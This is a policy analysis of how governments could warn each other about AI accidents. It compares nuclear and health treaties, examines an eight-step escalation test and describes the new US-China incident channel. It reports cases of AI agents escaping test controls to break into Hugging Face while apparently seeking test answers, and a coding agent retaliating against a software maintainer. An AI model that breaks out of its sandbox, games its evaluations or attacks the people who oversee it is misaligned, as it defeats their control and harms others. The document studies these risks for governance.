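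In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The amounts were harmless at that distance. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility. The measurements showed that something had happened and roughly where, but European governments couldn't force an explanation. Outside detection can also fail when a government controls the instruments. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests stopped sending data within days.

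SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China first gave WHO official figures in February 2003, after WHO had heard rumours and asked about them. The health regulations then in force required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not oblige China to report SARS. In April, under pressure, China raised its count of Beijing cases from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. SARS killed 774 people worldwide, and the outbreak led states to add the four questions.

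The new rules were in force when Covid-19 emerged. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission and from an online disease bulletin, not from a notification by the Chinese government. It asked for verification on 1 January and received details on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. This was still faster than in 2003, when months passed before WHO had official figures. But Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, which was the most important fact about the outbreak. Notification is of limited use if the government holds back what other countries need to know.

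### Why governments stay silent

A government that warns others may suffer for it immediately. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and their government told the world within days. Dozens of countries, including some that already had the variant, responded by banning flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the bans punished the country for being good at finding new variants. The International Health Regulations are meant to prevent this. A country that significantly interferes with travel or trade must give WHO its public health reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider, but nobody can penalise it for refusing.

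Often the national government doesn't know about an accident either, because people lower down don't pass on the bad news. A treaty that binds states can do little about this. Managers at Chernobyl passed on radiation readings that were far too low. During the SARS outbreak, military hospitals in Beijing did not report their patients to the city. In Wuhan, the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. OpenAI's staff weren't hiding anything when the warning from late May failed to reach the right managers, but the effect on outsiders was similar.

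Governments may also withhold warnings to protect secrets. The Soviet authorities had kept the design flaws of the Chernobyl reactor secret even from its operators. A government with a leading AI lab might fear that a warning would show a rival what the lab's unreleased model can do, or which government networks are vulnerable. It may also worry about having to explain the warning in court later. Under the 2001 articles, a notification is not an admission of fault, but the state that sends it can still face claims for damages.

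Sometimes officials aren't sure how serious an accident is. They fear starting a panic over an event that turns out to be minor, and waiting another day for better information always seems reasonable.

### The arithmetic of telling and hiding

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these pressures interact. Suppose a government must choose whether to tell other countries about an accident. If it tells them, it loses 50 units through lost trade and embarrassment. If it hides the accident, it loses nothing unless other countries find out, in which case it loses 100 units because they also stop trusting it. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected loss from hiding the accident is 100 × *p*. A government that cares only about its own losses will tell when this exceeds 50, which means when discovery is more likely than not.

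Now suppose that offers of help are worth 20 units to a government that tells, and that protection from trade penalties is worth 25.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost of telling | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help or protection | 20% | 50 | 20 | Hide |
| Good outside detection | 80% | 50 | 80 | Tell |
| Help only | 20% | 30 | 20 | Hide |
| Trade protection only | 20% | 25 | 20 | Hide |
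| Help and trade protection | 20% | 5 | 20 | Tell |

Outside detection can by itself persuade a government to report an accident. Where detection is poor, help and trade protection may be enough together even if neither is enough alone. They can also make up for mediocre detection. With help, the government in this example reports the accident once the chance of discovery passes 30%, instead of 50%. But trade protection must be reserved for governments that come forward, because if it also reduced the losses of those caught hiding an accident, it would make hiding more attractive too.

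A government that reports an accident after a week of silence must also admit the delay, which makes telling more damaging. If the damage from telling rises to 90, a government facing an 80% chance of discovery will keep hiding the accident, although it would have done better to tell on the first day. This may be part of why officials stick to a denial that looks hopeless from outside. A good warning system would therefore make the first message easy to send and treat a late warning more leniently than no warning.

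The calculation deliberately leaves out harm to people abroad, because a selfish government would ignore it, which is the reason for having a treaty. Real governments are less selfish and less calculating than this. Nobody knows the true figures for an AI accident, but the chance of discovery is probably low when the lab stays quiet, since several of the victims in 2026 had noticed nothing. The chance is higher when the lab publishes its findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, because the host government can't then keep the accident secret. For now, the labs' openness partly fills the role that radiation monitors play for reactors.

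### What would carry over to AI

The four questions of Annex 2 are the most promising model, because no list will anticipate every form an AI accident takes, just as none anticipated SARS. Researchers have already adapted the questions into criteria for AI incidents. The nuclear convention's duty to warn states that "may be" affected would also suit AI, because a warning about stolen weights is most useful before anyone has used the weights. The nuclear and chemical rules both cover private operators, so a duty to warn could also cover accidents at AI labs run by companies.

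WHO's power to act on unofficial information may be even more useful. For AI, the equivalent of the alarm at Forsmark would be a hospital's server logs, a journalist's story or a tip from an evaluator, and some organization would need the standing to take that evidence to the host government and expect an answer within a day. No international body has that role for AI. ECURIE's voluntary messages about small events would also be easy to copy, and they would give officials practice with the system before an emergency. Given what happened with Krško, officials would be wise to check that the messages arrive.

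Choosing whom to warn is harder after an AI accident than after a nuclear one. A nuclear authority can use the wind direction to predict which countries are at risk, but a leaked software flaw may affect every government, so it is safest to warn them all. The host state could send every government a short general alert and give the technical details in confidence to cyber response teams.

It may also be unclear which government should send the warning. The British institute's accident involved an American model in a British test, and a lab may rent its servers in a third country. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, states that share authority over an activity must each comply with the articles, and act jointly where appropriate. This rule is sensible because two warnings about the same accident would do less harm than none.

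The deadlines for AI accidents would need to be shorter. Twenty-four hours from the end of an assessment is quick for a disease that takes days to incubate, but slow for an escaped AI agent. The nuclear requirement to notify "forthwith" fits better, with a first message containing only what officials know by then.

After a reactor accident, the host state usually needs foreign experts and equipment, which gives it a reason to tell other states about the accident. The host state of an AI lab already has the experts, and the damage may be entirely abroad, so an offer of help is worth little to it. The affected states would need help from the host state instead. The Assistance Convention lets a state ask for help with an accident that began elsewhere, and an AI version could go further by requiring the host state to make the lab's engineers and records available.

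Trade protection is more valuable to a host state, because other countries are likely to respond to a warning by banning the lab's products. They could promise not to ban a company's products merely because its government gave a warning, and to explain any restrictions they do impose. Affected states must still be free to disconnect a model that is doing damage. Frightened governments easily break such promises, as the ban on flights from southern Africa showed, so a host state would have reason to doubt them.

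## Which AI accidents should trigger an international response?

A rule requiring governments to warn each other of AI accidents would need a threshold, because most lab accidents are too small to concern another country. Gomez and colleagues made the most detailed proposal, an eight-step test that they tried on ten real incidents. Assessors use it to put each incident into one of three classes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate their response, "alert" means other countries should get information or an offer of support, and "discard" means the incident needs no international response.

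### The eight steps

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and older fields such as public health and finance. They looked for criteria that help decide whether countries need to coordinate, that other fields already use, and that officials could apply with the limited information they have early on. For example, they dropped the criterion of which industry is affected, because a severe failure in farming can need as much coordination as one in banking.

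Assessors take the steps in this order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? They discard it if the answer is clearly no. If the evidence is weak, they keep the incident and go on investigating.
2. Do the applicable rules exclude this kind of AI system, as many exclude military ones? If so, they discard the incident. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own.
3. Has someone received expert-level help from an AI system with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a system? Any of these means "escalate", even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
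4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, they add up the harm and judge the incidents as a group. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or software component, 60 days for a similar way of using AI, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has the incident caused harm in any of ten categories, from physical injury to loss of privacy? If harm in one category has reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale, they escalate.
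6. Does the harm cross borders? They escalate if they can confirm harm in two or more countries. They also escalate if harm is still spreading across a border and either nobody can reverse it or stopping it takes action in another country. If harm is spreading across a border but neither condition holds, they send an alert.
7. Has the incident done permanent damage in one country that has consequences for others? If so, they escalate.
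8. Was the incident a near miss that would otherwise have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If both are true, they send an alert. Otherwise they discard the incident.

The rules for severity and borders need some revision. Under the detailed rules above, level 4 harm leads to escalation even if it stays inside one country, but elsewhere the same paper requires it to cross a border as well. The detailed rules also set no minimum severity for harm in two countries, so an agent that spoiled one web form in Canada and another in Mexico would technically qualify. Requiring at least level 3, meaning significant harm that somebody has to deal with, would exclude such trivial cases.

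To assess how permanent the damage is, assessors consider four stages of recovery: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring the society around it. At each stage they estimate *D*, from 0 to 1, as the share of the change that nobody can undo. If a thief has a copy of a model and the lab cannot regain control of it, *D* is 1 at the control stage and, under the rules, at both later stages.

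Gomez and colleagues also give a formula for the total damage, *C* × *N* × *D* + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost per victim, *N* is the number of victims, *D* is the share of the damage that is permanent and *C*ᵣ is the cost of getting back to a workable state. If an agent corrupts records at 40 hospitals at a cost of $1 million each, a quarter of the damage is permanent and repairs cost $5 million, the total is 40 × $1 million × 0.25 + $5 million = $15 million. Nobody would know these figures in the first hours, so assessors base their decision on the highest value of *D* that fits the evidence and revise it later. This follows a principle from environmental economics that it is worth paying something to keep options open when damage may be permanent and the facts are uncertain.

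### Three triggers that need no confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues give three reasons to escalate cases of AI help with weapons, stolen model weights and loss of developer control before anyone has confirmed harm. There is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a lab knows its model was stolen and a hospital abroad knows it was attacked, but neither knows the two are connected. The closest precedent is the short list of diseases that states must always report to the WHO.

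The theft trigger is sensibly narrow. It covers only models that, without their safeguards, would make misuse significantly easier, and it applies only until someone confirms that the stolen copy is contained. A lab wouldn't have to raise an international alert over the theft of an outdated model.

Gomez and colleagues define loss of control much more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Their definition covers any case in which the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. An agent that operated outside its developer's control for an afternoon could qualify until the developer showed that it could stop the agent. The broader definition suits a warning system, because waiting for proof that nobody can regain control would delay the warning.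 But a government that sends such a warning should say which definition it is using, or the recipients may assume the narrower, more serious one.

Using an AI model for help with a weapon will usually be misuse rather than a lab accident. The exception would be if a faulty update removed the model's safeguards for everyone.

### The test on ten incidents

To test the steps, the researchers worked through ten incidents on paper. For each incident, they asked at which step it would have led to a warning and what evidence assessors would have had by then. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed.

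| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Chatbot conversations harmed users' mental health | Escalate | Combined harm across borders, including deaths |
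| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-written fake news | Escalate | Combined harm at level 4 or 5 |
| A Russian network planted false stories for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Harm at level 4 or 5 |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Similar attacks could become severe |
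| Indian police broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later attacked a Canadian school | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

These results are weaker evidence about lab accidents than the number of cases suggests, because the part of the proposal that matters most for labs was tested least. No incident in the table involved stolen weights or an agent that had escaped from a lab's test, and none of the ten results came from the three triggers that need no confirmed harm. The closest was a hypothetical version of the ricin case in which an AI system had helped make the poison, which changed the result from "discard" to "escalate".

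The researchers also graded their own framework, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. In one passage they rate the combined mental health harm at level 4, but in another they say it never got past level 3 in any category, although both ratings lead to escalation. They also propose to exclude nothing, yet they discard the military incident, which they consider the most severe of the ten, because existing laws exclude military systems. They suggest that assessors should at least be able to refer such cases elsewhere.

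In nearly every case, assessors would have lacked some of the data they needed, mostly because the AI developer held it. The testers worked afterwards from published accounts, and an official on the first day would have had less information than they did.

### Why the rogue coding agent got only an alert

Gomez and colleagues sent an alert about the agent that attacked the software maintainer because retaliation against human oversight could do severe damage if many agents behaved that way. They rated the harm in this case at level 2 or 3, because it fell on one person's reputation. The case looks like a candidate for immediate escalation, since nobody has identified the agent's operator or underlying model, but they reasoned that the agent had acted within the software environment it was given and that the developer could still have intervened.

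The assumption about the developer fits poorly with the rule, which tells assessors to escalate when the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene. Nobody can confirm that ability for a developer they cannot identify, so assessors who read the rule literally would choose "escalate". If they skip that trigger and read the near-miss step literally, they would choose "discard", because nobody averted anything and the agent did publish its attack. An alert is a sensible result for an incident of this size, but assessors reach it only by reading both the trigger and the near-miss step loosely.

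One fix would be to escalate over an unidentified agent only if it has shown it can do serious damage, for example by breaking into a protected network. An anonymous agent that wrote a nasty blog post would then trigger an alert, and one that entered a hospital's servers would trigger escalation.

### Four faults in existing laws

Gomez and colleagues also used their test to look for weaknesses in the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, and found four.

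The most serious problem for lab accidents is that both laws mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, and a lab that loses its model weights may never see any. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* recommends working out how each kind of incident unfolds and who can observe each stage before setting a threshold.

Gomez and colleagues read California's law correctly in substance, but their citation for the definition of a critical safety incident, section 1107(d) of the Labor Code, needs a correction. Senate Bill 53 added separate chapters to two codes, each with its own definition, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows. The Labor Code chapter contains the whistleblower rules, and in FindLaw's copy its definition is at 1107(c), not (d). The labs' duty to report is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, part of which Counsel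 Stack reproduces. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the definition for that duty is at letter (d) in the same code. The California State Assembly analysis confirms that this definition, unlike the whistleblower one, leaves out thefts that only damage property.

The paper thus combines the section number of one definition with the letter of the other. One passage also says the reporting duty covers property damage. The duty is narrower than that, so correcting this strengthens the argument.

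In Europe, the criticism applies more to the AI Act than to the Code of Practice, which covers stolen weights even before anyone is hurt. But under the Code, a lab mentions near misses only in its follow-up reports on a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues note that the AI Office might hear of a near miss sooner through a lab's routine safety documents, though there too the lab decides whether it is important enough to include.

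Both laws also judge incidents one at a time, which can hide a pattern. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, requires these firms to add together related computer failures over a rolling six-month window. A similar rule would help with lab accidents, but the 30-day window that Gomez and colleagues suggest for technical causes looks too short. Anthropic's accident in January and the earliest of its other three, in April, happened at least two months apart in tests involving the same contractor. DORA's window would have covered both. The researchers concede that their windows can close before anyone discovers the older incident, and every lab in the 2026 cases was slow to discover something.

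Some legal thresholds are also impossible to apply quickly. The AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident, but an on-call engineer cannot work out which obligations those are during an emergency. California's figures for a catastrophic risk are clear but very high. DORA's thresholds are easier to use. A failure of a critical financial service is "major" if it exceeds limits such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours in duration, two affected EU countries or €100,000 in losses.

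Finally, both laws cover events, but some harm from AI is continuous. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. The researchers propose agreeing on a normal level of harm and reacting when it rises sharply above that level, as banks do with fraud. Most harm of this kind isn't a lab accident, but the same method might reveal one kind of lab accident, a bad update that makes a popular model worse for everyone overnight.

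### The Hugging Face break-in, step by step

Gomez and colleagues finished their test before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The result of applying the eight steps to that case depends heavily on the date and on who does the assessment.

On 8 July only OpenAI could have made an assessment. An AI system was clearly responsible, and no exclusion applied. The agents had got back onto the internet within a day of the tests resuming, even though staff had just tightened the controls. That cast doubt on whether OpenAI could correct the problem, but it could still have stopped the tests, so most assessors would probably have decided that it had control. Nobody knew of any harm outside the company, so the remaining question was whether the incident counted as a near miss. A cautious assessor would have sent an alert, because agents built to test hacking skills had reached the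 internet against their developer's wishes, which could happen at any lab. A sceptical one would have replied that nothing severe had come close to happening.

By 16 July Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. Outsiders could not tell whether the intruder had finished or was already inside another company. Nobody could confirm that its developer was able to stop it, so assessors applying the rule literally would escalate. If they instead followed the precedent of the software maintainer's case, they would assume that a developer somewhere was in control and continue to the later steps. Escalation seems better here because this agent had broken into a company whose files developers all over the world download.

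OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, which largely settled the question of control. Nobody had reported stolen weights. The internal warnings of 27 June and 5 July fall within 30 days of the break-in, so assessors would have grouped them with it, but they added no known harm to outsiders. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, which is probably level 2 or 3. The copying cannot be reversed, but it had no known consequences for another country. At the near-miss step, the result is again an alert, because the agents might have tampered with the public models Hugging Face hosts, which could have done severe damage in many countries. An assessor could object that the agents were looking for test answers and never came close to tampering.

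On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts at four other services, which it did not name. If one of the four was outside the United States, and if unauthorised use of an account counts as harm, assessors could confirm harm in two countries. The detailed rules would then require escalation, but the paper's shorter summary would still require only an alert. Only OpenAI and the services had the facts needed to decide.

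| Date | Who could assess it | Likely result | What assessors could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI | Alert | Whether anything severe had nearly happened |
| 16 July | Anyone who read Hugging Face's statement | Escalate | Whether to assume that an unknown developer has control |
| 21 July | Anyone who read OpenAI's statement | Alert | Whether tampering with public models was a near miss |
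| 28 July | OpenAI and the affected services | Alert, or escalate if a service was abroad | Whether using someone's account is harm, and which version of the rules applies |

Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July would have reopened the case, because assessors also group incidents in which different models behave the same way within about 90 days. Any of Anthropic's accidents after 12 April would be recent enough. But an assessor who accepts Anthropic's argument that its cases differ from OpenAI's would assess the two companies' cases separately.

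The classification was highest on 16 July, when people knew least, and fell once OpenAI came forward. This order works well as long as governments are as willing to lower a classification as to raise it. The prospect of a lower classification also gives a lab an incentive to identify itself quickly, since an accident is less alarming when the developer is known and can stop the agents.

### Other thresholds

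Other proposals set very different thresholds. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby reserves the term "emergency" for a risk of severe cross-border harm that no single country can cope with. He includes events in which people only suspect that AI is involved, so that governments can act before investigators are certain. This is useful because the first signs will often look like an ordinary outage. Truby wants governments to agree on triggers and a basic severity scale in advance, but does not supply them.

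The capacity test is better suited to deciding when to mobilise help than when to send a warning. The EU uses a looser version for cyberattacks. Its crisis network for national cyber authorities, EU-CyCLONe, becomes active when an incident is too much for one member state to handle or significantly affects at least two. An attack significantly affecting Estonia and Latvia could therefore qualify even if Germany could easily have coped with it.

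The OECD sorts events by size alone, into incidents, serious incidents and disasters. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) discusses "red lines", which are uses, behaviours or capabilities of AI that governments would treat as unacceptable. Governments would then use incident records to see where the lines need adjusting. Like three of the triggers, a red line needs no confirmed harm, but it could also apply to a model that has not yet had an accident.

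*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes the lowest threshold. It recommends that officials open a technical channel to another country as soon as a foreign connection seems plausible, before anyone publicly assigns blame.

The differences are clearest in two cases: the Hugging Face break-in as people understood it on 21 July, and a powerful model whose stolen weights are on a server abroad but have not yet hurt anyone.

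| Threshold | Stolen weights, not yet used | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The eight steps of Gomez and colleagues | Escalate | Alert |
| Level 4 harm on the severity scale, used alone | No warning | No warning |
| Truby's definition of an emergency | Possibly, because it includes risks | No |
| EU-CyCLONe's rule, if it covered such cases | Not yet | Only if it significantly affected a second EU country |
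| A plausible foreign connection | Warning | Warning, given the company's Paris office |

Any threshold based on the damage so far would exclude the stolen model. A threshold based on a plausible foreign connection would include both cases, but also almost every other accident, since nearly any accident on the internet could involve a foreign server.

### Too many warnings, or too late

A high threshold keeps the people who read the warnings from being overwhelmed, but it means warnings arrive after the damage is done. Gomez and colleagues face this trade-off at the first step of their process, when assessors may still be unsure whether AI was involved. Escalating then may cause needless alarm and make officials trust the system less, but waiting may let the harm spread.

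A system with two levels eases the problem, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warning prevents 10,000 units of harm if the accident turns out to be serious. It is then worth sending whenever the chance of a serious accident, multiplied by 10,000, exceeds the disruption the warning causes, measured in the same units. Escalation is disruptive because ministers meet and companies disconnect services. If it causes 1,000 units of disruption, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 10%. An alert that technical staff read at their desks might cause 10 units, so it is worth sending when the chance is above 0.1%.

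If an accident has a 2% chance of becoming serious and escalation is the only option, a sensible government says nothing, because it would spend 1,000 units to prevent an expected loss of 200. If it can send an alert instead, it spends only 10. This example assumes that alerts prevent as much harm as escalation, which overstates their effect. But even if alerts prevented only a tenth as much, this one would still be worth sending, because it would prevent an expected loss of 20 units.

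If so many alerts arrive that staff miss half of them, each alert prevents half as much harm on average, and the minimum probability that justifies sending one doubles to 0.2%. So the threshold for alerts should depend partly on how many the recipients can read. Governments could start with a fairly low threshold and raise it if alerts pile up. That would be easier than starting high, because officials would notice if they got too many alerts but might never learn of the warnings they didn't get.

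Some fields have added levels, but in 2018 the humanitarian agencies that work with the UN replaced their three disaster tiers with a single decision on whether to launch a full response. They consider scale, urgency, complexity, local capacity and the risk of failure. A single decision makes sense for sending money and senior staff, since a half-launched response is of little use. It suits information sharing less well, because a country can use even a little information to check its own networks.

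A host state that expects embarrassment or trade losses from escalation will be tempted to play down every accident by calling it an alert, the milder level. The three triggers that need no confirmed harm limit this temptation because they leave less to judgement. For example, if someone has stolen a dangerous model and nobody has contained the copy, the host state has to escalate. Affected states should also be able to upgrade an alert to the higher level themselves, since they may know of damage that the host state has not seen.

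The scheme's alerts are also meant to bring support to countries that cannot cope alone. Assessors are supposed to consider whether an affected country has the capacity to respond, but Gomez and colleagues found that nobody has the information to judge this during an incident. In public health, 196 states report every year on 15 kinds of capacity, using 35 indicators. A similar report for AI could list a country's response teams, its technical staff and the essential services that depend on AI. A country such as Kenya or Estonia could complete one now, without waiting for a treaty or for an American lab to report anything.

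## What have governments agreed about warning each other of AI accidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It appears to be the first arrangement between governments for that purpose alone, but neither side has published any rules for it or promised to use it. The G7, the OECD and the UN collect or discuss information about AI but do not require governments to warn each other. The European Union requires its members to warn each other in some cases, mainly under its cybersecurity law.

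### How the US-China channel came about

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and more than two years passed without another round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents with frontier systems. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

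On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, an issue China has long wanted to reopen. The Chinese trade negotiator confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI but did not publicly respond to the proposal.

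Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the US government published a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own text the next day. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are only a few lines long and nearly identical. The American text schedules the next round of the dialogue for "by November 2026" and the Chinese text for "in November 2026".

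The American fact sheet refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Most researchers use that word for systems far more capable than any person, so someone who read only the fact sheet might think the channel was only for accidents with such systems. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The Chinese wording is safer for any future rules because it clearly covers the kind of accident that has already happened.

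Xinhua's account of a briefing by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, does not mention the incident channel (*Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Wang said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xi had also spoken of guarding against misuse and malicious use. A lab accident is neither, so Chinese officials may have been thinking more about hackers and terrorists than about an AI agent escaping from a test.

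Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

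Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole US-China relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke noted in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump had given no details of the guardrails.

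The September texts record only an agreement to establish the channel, and Bessent still described it in those terms seven weeks later. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened.

### What the public texts do not settle

| Question | What officials have said in public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "National security events" in the September proposal, "SI" or "AI incidents" in the official texts, "serious incidents" in Bessent's November speech | Whether stolen weights, near misses and accidents that affect only third countries count |
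| Is a warning compulsory? | The US proposed a communication channel, not a treaty | Whether either side would break a promise by staying silent |
| Who staffs the channel? | The official texts name no agency | Which office answers, and whether it is open at night |
| How fast must the other side answer? | The official texts set no deadline | Whether a side must even confirm that it has received a message |
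| What follows an alert? | The texts mention only communication | Whether a side must investigate, share records or help stop the incident |

The first question is hard to answer because officials have used three different descriptions in seven weeks. The September proposal would cover an escaped agent that attacks power stations, but it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which had no known effect on Chinese or American security. Gomez and colleagues have proposed eight steps that could settle such cases, but neither government has said it is considering them.

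Warnings are especially awkward when a model's weights are stolen. If a thief copied an American lab's model, American officials might well suspect Chinese hackers, so warning China would mean warning the suspected thief. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that accusations of AI theft already divide the two countries. The US might decide to warn everyone except China. If the thief turned out to be a criminal gang, China would be as exposed as any other country but would not have been warned.

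It is also unclear who would answer a warning call. In the earlier dialogue, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's supporting agencies included its internet regulator and its ministries for science and industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The treasury secretary and trade officials conducted the September 2026 talks, and although trade officials can reach an agreement, they do not monitor networks overnight.

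The choice of office matters because a government can only pass on what it knows. China's internet regulator already receives reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, often within hours, so including it would give the channel a source of information. The United States has no equivalent federal office for lab accidents, because labs report them to state offices. There's no evidence that anyone in Washington knew about OpenAI's agents on 8 July, so even a reliable line to Beijing would probably have carried no warning about them that day.

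### What earlier hotlines show

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which avoided misheard words and gave leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so both sides knew that the line worked and that someone was at the other end.

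The link was useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to help the ship. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were there. An AI warning would often serve the same purpose, since the receiving country may already see an intrusion and need to know what it is.

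The 1963 agreement set up a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union but did not require them to use it for accidents. In September 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to use the hotline for such urgent messages. The US-China channel is at roughly the same stage as the nuclear hotline in 1963, because the two countries have agreed to have a channel but have no duty to use it for accidents.

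In 1987 Washington and Moscow added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have staff on duty around the clock and exchange messages in agreed formats. Most messages are routine, such as notices that a missile or bomber has moved. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides sent each other about 25,000 notifications. They kept using the centers after almost all their other cooperation had ended. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia used this system to notify the United States shortly before it fired a new type of missile at the city of Dnipro.

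Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. The two countries set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week. The two countries added a defence hotline in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call and the Chinese defence minister declined. His ministry said the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

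Equipment was not the problem in either case. Chinese officers generally need political approval before they talk to a foreign counterpart in a crisis, and approval takes time. Beijing also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the two sides did not agree to resume them until November 2023. Some Chinese strategists object that a hotline may encourage American forces to take more risks near China because those forces expect to resolve any incident by talking.

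The same could happen to an AI channel. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. China might one day respond to such a step by no longer communicating through the channel. Keeping chips out of the AI talks, as Greer did in September, partly protects the channel. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended this in July.

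A hotline can also fail because the side at fault doesn't use it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan, another nuclear power. Nobody died. The two armies have had a hotline for decades, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it. India publicly acknowledged the accident only on 11 March, after Pakistan had revealed it. This is probably the closest precedent for a lab accident, because a technical fault in one country affected another, which could easily have taken it for an attack.

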